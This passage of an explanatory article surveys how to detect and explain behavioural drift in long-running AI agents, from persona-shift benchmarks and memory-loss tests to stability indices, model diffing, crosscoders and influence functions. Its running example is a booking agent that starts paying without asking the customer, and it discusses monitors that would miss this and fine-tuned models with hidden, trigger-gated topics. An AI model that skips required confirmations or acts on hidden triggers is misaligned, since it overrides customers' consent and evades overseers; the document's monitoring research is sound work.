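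*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) states that no accepted rule separates drift from sensible adaptation. In its examples, it is acceptable for an agent to reorder its priorities because of new intelligence, but not to pursue a wrong interpretation of its commander's intent. The booking agent's log should therefore record any permission the customer gives later in the run. If the customer wrote "stop asking me about train tickets" at message 30, a missing confirmation for a train ticket at message 40 is not drift.

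Agents in long runs may also fail by doing too little. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, agents often ran out of time after making partial progress or stopped without properly checking whether they had finished. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps working until an external check confirms that it has completed the required number of items. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than a series of independent attempts, but fell behind as the sessions grew. Such a decline shows a change in the agent's performance, but not necessarily in its goals.

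### The same questions at twelve points in a coding session

*ContextEcho* looks for changes in how a model talks about itself, without introducing a competing goal. Its main test uses a real session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The method works as follows:

1. Save the state of the session at 12 points, including some just before and after a compaction.
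2. At each point, make a copy, ask the model an unrelated question, record its answer and delete the copy. The original session never contains the question, so one measurement cannot affect the next.
3. Ask the same question after a control transcript of meaningless placeholder text, with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns.
4. Have an LLM judge score each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it keeps to the model's usual manner as an assistant.
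5. Subtract the average score after the real session from the average after the control.

One question asks for the model's favourite programming language. After the control text, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after the coding session it might choose Python. If the scores average 2.8 after the control and 2.1 after the session, the gap is 0.7.

The main results use five questions about coding. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The negative gap means that Command R7B kept to its usual manner slightly better after the real session. A 23rd model, Kimi K2.6, had a gap of +1.00, but the researchers tested it at only one point. Of the 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither a model's developer nor whether it used reasoning predicted the size of the gap. In an extension from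 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

The gap often appeared early. In the first 1,500 steps of the session, some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 5 at ten evenly spaced points in each of 57 sessions. The gap was present at the first point and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction made little difference. The average change across 169 compactions was −0.03, which is within the equivalence bounds of ±0.08 set in advance.

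The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with untruncated sessions. This check was useful because the main tests used a window of only about 30,000 characters, and there is less reason to expect the gap to grow if the model reads the same amount of text at every point.

The controls also suggest that the models adopt a different manner once they are in the middle of any real work, rather than changing gradually. Shuffled transcripts and transcripts from unrelated sessions shifted the models' tone about as much as the real history did. Some models may also have been imitating Claude, which wrote the transcript, much as the newer trading agents continued GPT-4o mini's drift.

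The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but five judges from different model families disagreed even about whether the average was positive or negative. They agreed more closely on which models drifted most. The researchers therefore added a test that needs no judge. They asked the models for a single command with no other text. After the real session, the four Anthropic models broke this format more often than they did after the control, and several models from other companies gave much longer replies.

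These changes did not make the models worse at their work. Real session text improved the accuracy of the models' next tool call when they continued a coding task, probably because it contained useful details. *ContextEcho* therefore provides good evidence that a model's manner can change early in a run, but little evidence of whether the booking agent will stop asking for confirmation.

### Fluent answers and lost facts

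An agent can keep the same manner and goals while the information it relies on gets worse. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure this over many sessions. Their software generates a history of conversations in which it plants facts, changes some of them and adds similar ones. At ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50, the agent answers questions about these facts, and a fixed rule checks each answer. They separate four mechanisms:

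- **Compression:** the agent loses a detail when it summarises or rewrites its memory. The score is the share of facts no longer in memory at the end.
- **Interference:** the fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out. The score is the fall in accuracy on facts that remain stored.
- **Revision:** the agent gives an old value after the fact has changed. The score is the share of changed facts for which it does so.
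- **Maintenance:** an operation such as replacing the model causes the agent to lose facts. The score is the extra loss compared with an otherwise identical run without the replacement.

The maintenance test changes the weights, so it measures drift between versions. The other three mechanisms can operate while the model stays the same.

The table shows the losses for four of the ten memory systems, all running on gpt-6-luna. Lower numbers are better.

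| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, which stores the original text and retrieves passages | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Summarize, which keeps a running summary | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating, which repeatedly rewrites its notes | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| SimpleMem, which extracts and stores separate items | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

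Naive RAG and Consolidating made different errors, which a single average would hide. Naive RAG never lost a fact but often returned an old version. Consolidating usually gave the latest version of a changed fact but lost almost all the facts that stayed the same.

Tests of an agent's conduct can miss such losses. In one experiment with Naive RAG, GPT-4o mini became less accurate as similar entries accumulated. It increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, and rarely said that it did not know. The booking agent might likewise show a customer another traveller's baggage allowance while still asking before every payment, politely and in the right format, so a company that tested only for the confirmation would find no drift.

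Zhu and colleagues note that their prompt asked only for a value, which discouraged the model from saying it didn't know. But when they turned the questions into tasks, such as writing an email that needed a remembered detail, accuracy fell further. Most failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information. A long-run test therefore needs questions with known answers as well as checks on behaviour. Finding which stored record caused a wrong answer is a separate task.

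### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* proposes summarising an agent's stability in an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Response consistency has a weight of 30%, tool use 25%, coordination between agents 25%, and a group of measures that includes errors and human interventions 20%. The proposed monitor calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

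In the paper's best-known result, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. This result comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, so it reflects the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence of how soon or how often deployed agents drift. This is easy to miss because the limitations section describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services. The paper also uses an index below 0.85 as the threshold for drift when calculating the median, but 0.75 for its monitor.

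In the simulation, drift speeds up. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Those two periods alone account for a fall of 0.16 + 0.38 = 0.54. But the paper reports that the fastest-declining of the four groups of measures fell by 46% over 500 interactions. Since the index is a weighted average of the four groups and cannot start above 1, it could have fallen by at most 0.46, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

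*ContextEcho* found a different pattern in real transcripts, with an early change followed by a slight decline. It measures a single model's manner, whereas the index covers the work of several agents, so the result does not directly refute the simulation. But no comparable measurements support the accelerating curve. Drift did grow with the length of the run in experiments by Arike and colleagues and by Saebo and colleagues, where the agent kept meeting arguments against its instructions or had a long record of pursuing another goal. How drift develops may therefore depend on what is in the context as well as how full it is.

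The index uses an agent's own first 20 interactions as its baseline. If the agent's manner changes almost immediately, as some models' did in *ContextEcho*, the baseline already includes the change. Using answers from a fresh session as the baseline avoids this problem.

As with the disposition scores, averaging can hide a serious change in one measure. Suppose the booking agent stops asking for confirmation, and the measure of its tool sequence drops from 1 to 0 while every other measure stays at 1. That measure has a third of the 25% weight for tool use, so the index falls only to about 0.92 and the monitor raises no alert.

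### A monitor based on text similarity

A company may want a cheaper check that runs on every message. *Nautilus Compass* does this for coding agents by comparing each user prompt with short example sentences. Some describe good practice, such as checking that a website works after an update, and others describe past mistakes, such as writing a password into the code. The software converts the texts into embeddings, finds the three good and three bad examples most similar to the prompt, and calculates

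score = (average similarity to the good examples) − (average similarity to the bad examples).

The averages are weighted, and users' feedback can change the weights. If the two averages are 0.50 and 0.56, the score is −0.06. This is below the alert threshold of −0.032, so the software adds a warning to the model's context. Scoring a prompt takes about 0.16 seconds on an ordinary processor and needs no access to the model.

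However, the formula does not include the agent's conduct. Suppose a bad example for the booking agent reads "I pay with the stored card without asking". A customer who writes "Pay for it with my stored card" could trigger an alert even if the agent then asks for confirmation as usual. A change of subject, such as from browsing hotels to paying for them, could trigger a series of alerts. If the agent stopped asking for confirmation but customers kept sending the same requests, the score would not change.

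In the developer's own sessions, about 80% of the false alerts came from automatic notices that the harness inserted. Some of these notices contained technical words that also appeared in the bad examples. A filter now excludes the notices, but it would not prevent false alerts when a real user changes the subject.

The monitor reached an AUC of 0.92 on 100 invented prompts, but only after the developer had added examples based on prompts it had misclassified in the same set. The paper's abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test says the results are still to come. The labels describe whether a prompt resembles good or bad practice, so even a high AUC would not show that the monitor can detect a change in the agent.

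A similarity score is more useful when it compares the agent's answers to the same question, as Bridgeford and Helm do with groups of agents. The company could copy the booking session at several points, as in *ContextEcho*, and make the same payment request in each copy and in a fresh session, using a test account to avoid real payments. It could then check the log for a confirmation.

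## Explaining what changed

After finding drift in an agent, an investigator still has to describe how its behaviour has changed. The tests described so far detect only changes the investigator thought to look for. If the booking agent has also started recommending more expensive hotels, a test of its confirmations will not reveal it. Model diffing means finding and describing the differences between two models, or two versions of one model, without choosing in advance which behaviours to examine.

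### What an explanation has to predict

A useful explanation lets someone predict what the agent will do on prompts that weren't used to produce the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard and calls it counterfactual simulatability. Suppose the explanation is that the June agent skips the confirmation question when a customer mentions an earlier booking. It predicts that the agent will skip the question on new requests that mention an earlier booking, and will ask it again if the mention is removed. "The June agent is less careful" predicts neither, and almost any later mistake would seem to confirm it.

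The new prompts are essential because any two sets of answers differ in some way. A language model asked to list the differences will produce a list even if the March agent wrote all two thousand answers.

An explanation of this kind describes the change without identifying its cause. Karvonen and colleagues likewise limit the word "explanation" to claims about behaviour that an experiment can test, excluding claims about a model's internal computation or its training data.

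*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) measured how well descriptions met the standard, using pairs of small classifiers. One language model read a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and described how the two differed. A second language model received the description, some new inputs and one classifier's outputs, and predicted the other classifier's outputs. In one test, the classifiers in each pair disagreed on 20–25% of inputs. With the best descriptions, the predictions were right 83% of the time where the classifiers agreed and 64% of the time where they disagreed.

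That works out at about 79% overall, but copying the first classifier's output would score 75–80% without any description. Copying would get every disagreement wrong, however, so the 64% on disagreements shows that the descriptions contained real information. An explanation of drift also needs a separate score for the prompts on which March and June differ.

### Listing differences between paired answers

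The simplest way to find a difference nobody expected is to have a language model read both versions' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this as follows:

1. Send the same 1,000 prompts, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, to both models, and keep one answer from each.
2. Show a language model each prompt with its two answers, and have it list the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
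3. Replace the models' names with a placeholder, convert the differences into embeddings and group similar ones. With the placeholder, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" land in the same group.
4. Have a language model summarise each group as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
5. Restore the names and assign the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences in the group point to. Discard the group if fewer than 65% point the same way.
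6. Have a judge check each hypothesis against the original answers, and drop those it contradicts.
7. Test the rest on 500 new prompts. The judge sees the two answers in random order and picks the one that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. Its instructions do not reveal which model the hypothesis is about.

If the judge picks the predicted model on R of the n new prompts and the other model on W of them, then

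frequency = (R + W) / n

accuracy = R / (R + W).

Suppose the hypothesis is that the June agent recommends more expensive hotels than the March agent. If the judge picks June on 40 of 500 prompts, March on 10 and neither on 450, the frequency is 10% (50 of 500) and the accuracy is 80% (40 of 50).

Earlier work combined how often a behaviour appears and how consistently it appears in the predicted model into one score, (R − W) / n. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the predicted model scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears on every prompt, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time, gets the same score, even though the first could be a rare and serious fault and the second is barely a difference.

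A judge choosing at random would have an accuracy of 50%, so whether a higher accuracy is meaningful depends on the number of prompts behind it. In one of the comparisons below, the hypothesis that a model gives harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts) but an accuracy of 100%. Random choices would be correct on all 17 prompts only once in about 131,000 attempts. By contrast, an accuracy of 63% on 50 prompts is within the range that random choices would often produce. If the method generates 40 hypotheses, about two would pass a 5% significance test by luck.

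### Counting features with a reader model

A second method looks for patterns in the answers with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list. If h is the activation at one token, then

h ≈ constant + Σ fⱼ · dⱼ.

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate sum that uses few features, so almost all the fⱼ are zero at any one token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as an apology or a table. Nobody chooses these features in advance, unlike the trait directions described earlier.

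Kempf and colleagues adapted a 2025 method of this kind. They passed both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which served as the reader, and recorded which features each answer activated. They then selected the features that were active much more often in one set of answers than in the other. For example, a feature for tables that is active in 1% of March answers and 14% of June answers would be a strong candidate. A language model labelled the selected features from examples and turned them into 40 hypotheses.

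The activations come from the reader, so the method needs only black-box access to the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues gave the reader each prompt along with the answer, which the original method did not. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

### The two methods compared

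Kempf and colleagues ran both methods on three pairs of models in February 2026. One pair included a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and another included a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair was the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. Three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. A claim about punctuation is at the bottom of the abstraction scale, and one about how a model reasons is near the top.

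| Average over hypotheses | Listing differences | Reader with sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | over 87% | over 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |

The methods differ most clearly in how abstract their descriptions are. Both found that the Gemini preview used more tables, but the first described tables that "present organized and structured information" and the second described more pipe and hyphen characters. The first description is easier for a manager to act on, while an engineer could check the second with a simple search. Kempf and colleagues describe the methods as closely matched on accuracy for Gemini, though the reader's average is nine points higher.

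Each method also found things the other missed. Only the list of differences showed that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496, and invented facts more often. The reader identified a tendency towards aggressive, high-growth business strategies and described the preview's extra mathematical notation more explicitly.

The Gemini result is the most relevant to drift because Google made the change for its own reasons. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by counting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change.

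Neither method found the Gemma model's assumption about gender, even though the model showed it when asked what to wear to a wedding. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal such an assumption, and 200 answers to each of those from both models showed no significant difference. Answers to 513 suitable prompts from a larger collection showed none either. General conversation would be just as uninformative about the booking agent, so the travel company needs prompts in which customers pay for things, including some from returning customers.

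The judge was unreliable on this topic too. It labelled one answer as assuming a female user because the answer advised modest dress "especially for women", but it labelled another answer neutral even though it contained the same phrase. In both methods, the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped write the hypotheses and then judged them, so it may have approved its own mistakes. Direct counts, like those for tables, avoid this problem.

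Access to token probabilities helped less than one might expect. Kempf and colleagues looked for the points in an answer where the two Gemini versions' next-token probabilities differed most, then generated 20 continuations from each version at those points. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as a heading in one version and bold text in the other.

### Features shared by two models or exclusive to one

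With the weights of both versions, an investigator can compare their activations directly. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models. Each feature has the same strength fⱼ in both but a separate direction in each:

h(March) ≈ constant + Σ fⱼ · aⱼ

h(June) ≈ constant + Σ fⱼ · bⱼ.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the June model's activations, its March direction aⱼ should shrink to nothing. The usual measure compares the lengths of the two directions:

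Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖bⱼ‖ − ‖aⱼ‖) / max(‖aⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)].

Δ is 0.5 when the lengths are equal, 1 when the feature exists only in June, and 0 when it exists only in March. With lengths of 0.1 in March and 2 in June, Δ is 0.975, so an investigator would count the feature as new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of these new features can be artefacts. Early crosscoders limited the number of active features by adding a penalty of fⱼ · (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖) for each one. This penalty can produce a false "June-only" label in two ways.

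The first arises when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the March model. Training can then shrink the concept's March direction to zero, because this reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept is still in the March model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there.

The second arises because the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder stores a concept once or twice. Suppose a concept has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 if the concept is stored as one shared feature, and 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 if it is stored as a March-only feature and a separate June-only feature. A concept that never changed can therefore appear as one feature lost and another gained.

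To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well a feature supposedly exclusive to one model could explain the other model's activations. They found the multiple of the feature that best fitted each model's activations, then divided the other model's multiple by the first model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is exclusive to the first model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

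They applied this check to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the check. A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It limits how many features can be active and does not penalise their length, so storing one concept as two features takes up two of the allowed places. The chat-exclusive features found with BatchTopK included some for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

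*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the opposite error. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models at once, so it tends to learn shared features first and can miss those exclusive to one model. The paper's design reserves part of the feature list for each model and prevents those features from helping to reconstruct the other. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually gave more false positives, some of which were shared concepts labelled as exclusive.

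Their method also works on models with different architectures, which would matter if a provider replaced a model with an entirely new one. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how far the model censored answers on sensitive topics in China.

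The number of features that look exclusive to one model is a poor measure of drift, because it depends partly on the training rule. A crosscoder with features reserved for one model could fill some of them even if the March and June models were identical. An investigator should therefore alter each important feature to see whether the answers change. The investigator should also run the whole comparison on two copies of the same model as a null test.

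### Activation differences on unrelated text

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They computed the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions and averaged it across samples.

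To interpret the average difference, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also added a scaled-up copy to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the altered model advised tripling the risk.

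The researchers tested whether these clues were useful by giving them to GPT-5 and asking it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to both models. It named the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation clues. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the clues and 1% without them.

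The researchers warn that these models were unusually easy to interpret. All the training examples for each model shared a theme, so the model could predict them better by favouring that theme on every input, even unrelated web text. Removing this bias made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting.

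Mixing one part ordinary text with ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the signal considerably, and with equal parts GPT-5 could no longer reliably name the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad training for chat left little or no readable trace. A provider's routine update probably combines many kinds of data, so it may resemble these cases more than the 33 models. The method is better suited to an open model that someone has fine-tuned for one purpose.

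### Models that describe their own weight changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe changes to their own weights. They made thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known description of the change. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, a small add-on, so that any of these versions with the adapter attached would give the matching description when asked what it had been trained on. Finally, they tested the adapter on versions that were not used to train it.

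In the main experiment, each version had a topic that it mentioned only when the user's message began with a secret code. One version, for example, brought up basketball in answers about language models when given the right code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

| Method, on Qwen3 4B | Average score |
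|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Ask it 20 varied questions, then have another model guess | 1.38 |
| Attach the adapter and ask | 4.76 |

This was a large improvement over ordinary self-report, and it did not depend on the codes used in training. The score was still 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code.

However, the adapter learned a narrow task. A second adapter, trained to recover the headline behind a set of fictional news stories, scored 4.22 on new examples of that task. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as asking the model directly. An investigator would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect before choosing an adapter, which defeats much of the purpose of model diffing.

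The adapters also failed to report when the hidden behaviour appears. Goel and colleagues trained a version to name the secret code and tested it on 100 examples for each of five models. It got none right, while random guessing would be right about one time in a thousand. They suggest that a model can reproduce a behaviour more easily than it can work backwards to the input that triggers it. For the booking agent, a description such as "pays without asking" would be incomplete, because the company also needs to know which customers are affected.

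### Editing prompts to test an explanation

An investigator can find the conditions for a behaviour by changing the prompt and observing the effect. Karvonen and colleagues automated this in a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 answers to each of many prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The agent typically runs 5 to 15 such experiments before it writes an explanation, and a judge scores how well the experiments support that explanation.

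In one case, Gemma 3 27B read a short program and misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. The function added a random number to a minimum, but its parameters were called "max" and "min", and the model seemed to treat them as the limits of the range. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

CHIVE studies one model at a time, but the same edits can explain drift if the investigator applies them to both versions. Suppose that in March the booking agent confirms 91% of payments when the customer mentions an earlier booking and 92% when the mention is removed. In June, the figures are 40% and 90%. The mention barely changes the confirmation rate in March but lowers it sharply in June, which supports the explanation much better than the June figures alone. Thirty answers per prompt are enough to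 detect a change this large. By the earlier formula, an investigator with that many answers would usually detect a fall from 90% to 60% but often miss a smaller one.

Such an experiment costs little. A full CHIVE investigation used about $2 of API calls, not counting the cost of running the model under study. But an edit to a long prompt can change several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues also do not treat CHIVE's written explanations as true, and rely only on the measured effect of each edit.

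### Whether internal tools improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues then used these measured effects to test tools that read activations. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript from Gemma 3 27B and a proposed edit. The predictor estimated the probability that the edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. The edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points in the true cases and by at most 15 in the false cases.

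Some predictors could also call one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of activations. The third was a sparse autoencoder, this time applied to Gemma's own activations. All three kinds of tool had helped investigators in earlier tests on fine-tuned models. The table shows the AUC over 1,294 proposed edits.

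| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for different numbers of tool calls, and after another model revised the prompts overnight to improve them.

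The tools did change the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. In one case they made the answer worse. A user asked about streamers on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

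More generally, the descriptions named the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but only 3 of 479 true cases contained a statement that one caused the other. Most of the descriptions' other content was already visible in the transcript.

Defenders of internal methods could reply that the test covers only behaviour that an investigator can explain by editing a prompt, which does not require an internal tool. Activations may be more useful when no clean edit exists, such as when a model might have recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The rules also barred predictors from altering activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment, but researchers validated the crosscoder features for censorship by altering activations. The behaviours were also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and more complex behaviour may have clearer internal signs.

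These replies narrow the negative result, but they don't show that the tools work in the harder cases. In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the company often uses such tools in its published safety assessments, where nobody can check the answers. They conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output should be treated only as suggestive evidence. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so they had little incentive to reach that conclusion.

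Another defence of internal tools is that they are best at suggesting hypotheses to test by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool may still save effort when there are thousands of transcripts to search, but these four cases give little reason to think that it finds causes that couldn't be guessed from a description of the behaviour.

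The negative result is compatible with the successes of activation and weight differences because the tasks were different. In those experiments, the investigator had to name what a model had been fine-tuned on, and a theme such as cats or stocks stood out because nothing in the input explained it. In CHIVE, the investigator has to identify which part of the input caused an ordinary behaviour in a single model. The relevant concept is already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little.

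Explaining drift after a provider's update falls between the two tasks. As in the fine-tuning experiments, there are two versions to compare, but the change may be broad and depend on details of the prompt. CHIVE did not test crosscoders or any other comparison of two versions. A fair test would give one predictor the March agent's transcripts and another the same transcripts plus a crosscoder's findings, then ask both to predict which new requests the June agent will respond to differently.

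## Tracing a change to training data

Suppose the provider fine-tuned the model on 50,000 customer conversations between March and June, and the new model skips the confirmation when a customer mentions an earlier booking. It may have learned this from conversations with impatient regulars, or from something less obvious. Training-data attribution ranks training examples by how much they contributed to a given behaviour. It requires the training data and usually the weights, so only the provider can attempt it. Tracing changes made outside the weights, such as a new memory record, requires different methods.

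### What retraining would show

Attribution aims to determine how the model would behave if one example had been left out of training. The direct method is to train again without that example and compare the two models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gold-standard definition of influence, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the computation is typically infeasible. Scoring each of the 50,000 conversations would take 50,000 extra training runs.

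Even with unlimited computing power, testing the effect of removing each training example on its own would often be uninformative. If 400 conversations teach the agent to skip the question, removing one leaves 399, and the behaviour hardly changes. Each conversation therefore scores close to zero, even though the 400 together are the whole cause.

Random variation in training hides small effects too. Two training runs on identical data give different models because the starting values and the order of the examples vary. Suppose the confirmation rate varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and removing one conversation changes it by 0.1 points. Detecting that effect would take about 14,000 training runs with the conversation and 14,000 without it, by the rule for minimum detectable drift.

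Researchers therefore usually test groups of examples. They rank the data with a method that needs little compute, remove the top-ranked group, retrain, and compare the result with a model trained after removing a random group of the same size. If the two models behave alike, the researchers have not found the cause with that ranking.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on example z, which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts it, and let L(θ) be the average loss over all N training examples. A gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The estimate follows in four steps:

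1. Give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimises L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ).
2. At the minimum, the gradient is zero: ∇L(θ) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, starting from ε = 0. The result is H · (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ). H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
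4. Let φ be any measure of the behaviour. By the chain rule, dφ/dε = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so

change in φ after removal ≈ (1/N) · ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The formula combines the gradient of the behaviour (the query gradient), the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the example. If φ is the loss on a reply in which the booking agent pays without asking, a positive result means that removing the example would make that reply less likely.

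The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that removing the example changes the weights only slightly. But language-model training usually stops before reaching one. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. A widely used approximation called EK-FAC breaks it into much smaller pieces, layer by layer.

Dropping the Hessian and comparing the two gradients directly takes less compute. The choice of comparison can reverse the ranking. For example, suppose a model has only two weights and the query gradient is (1, 0).

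| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (0.5, 0) |
| Dot product with the query gradient | 3 | 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity to the query gradient | 0.6 | 1 |

The dot product estimates how much one small training step on the example would change the behaviour. Example A scores higher because it changes the first weight six times as much as B does, even though most of its effect is elsewhere. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the weight change, so B scores higher on that measure.

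Comparing gradients by dot product or cosine similarity can mislead. The dot product favours examples with large gradients, whatever the reason for their size. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients, so a ranking by dot product may favour short answers. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size, so it can rank an example first even if that example barely moved the weights.

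Several methods build on these comparisons:

- TracIn adds up dot products at several checkpoints saved during training.
- TRAK compresses the gradients with a random projection and uses an approximate Hessian.
- LESS compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity, after adjusting them for the way the training algorithm scales its steps.
- DABGO, the method that Berdoz and colleagues propose, works in reverse. It trains one copy of the model towards the text in question and another copy away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies.

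Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO by removing the top-ranked 0.1% to 0.6% of a small model's training data and retraining from scratch. This raised the loss on the generated text being traced more than removing the top-ranked data from three rival rankings did. They had the resources to run this test for only four generated texts, on a model trained on 2 million tokens.

### Removing harmful advice and retraining

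In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied the removal test to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions, and a judge classed about 45% of its answers as misaligned.

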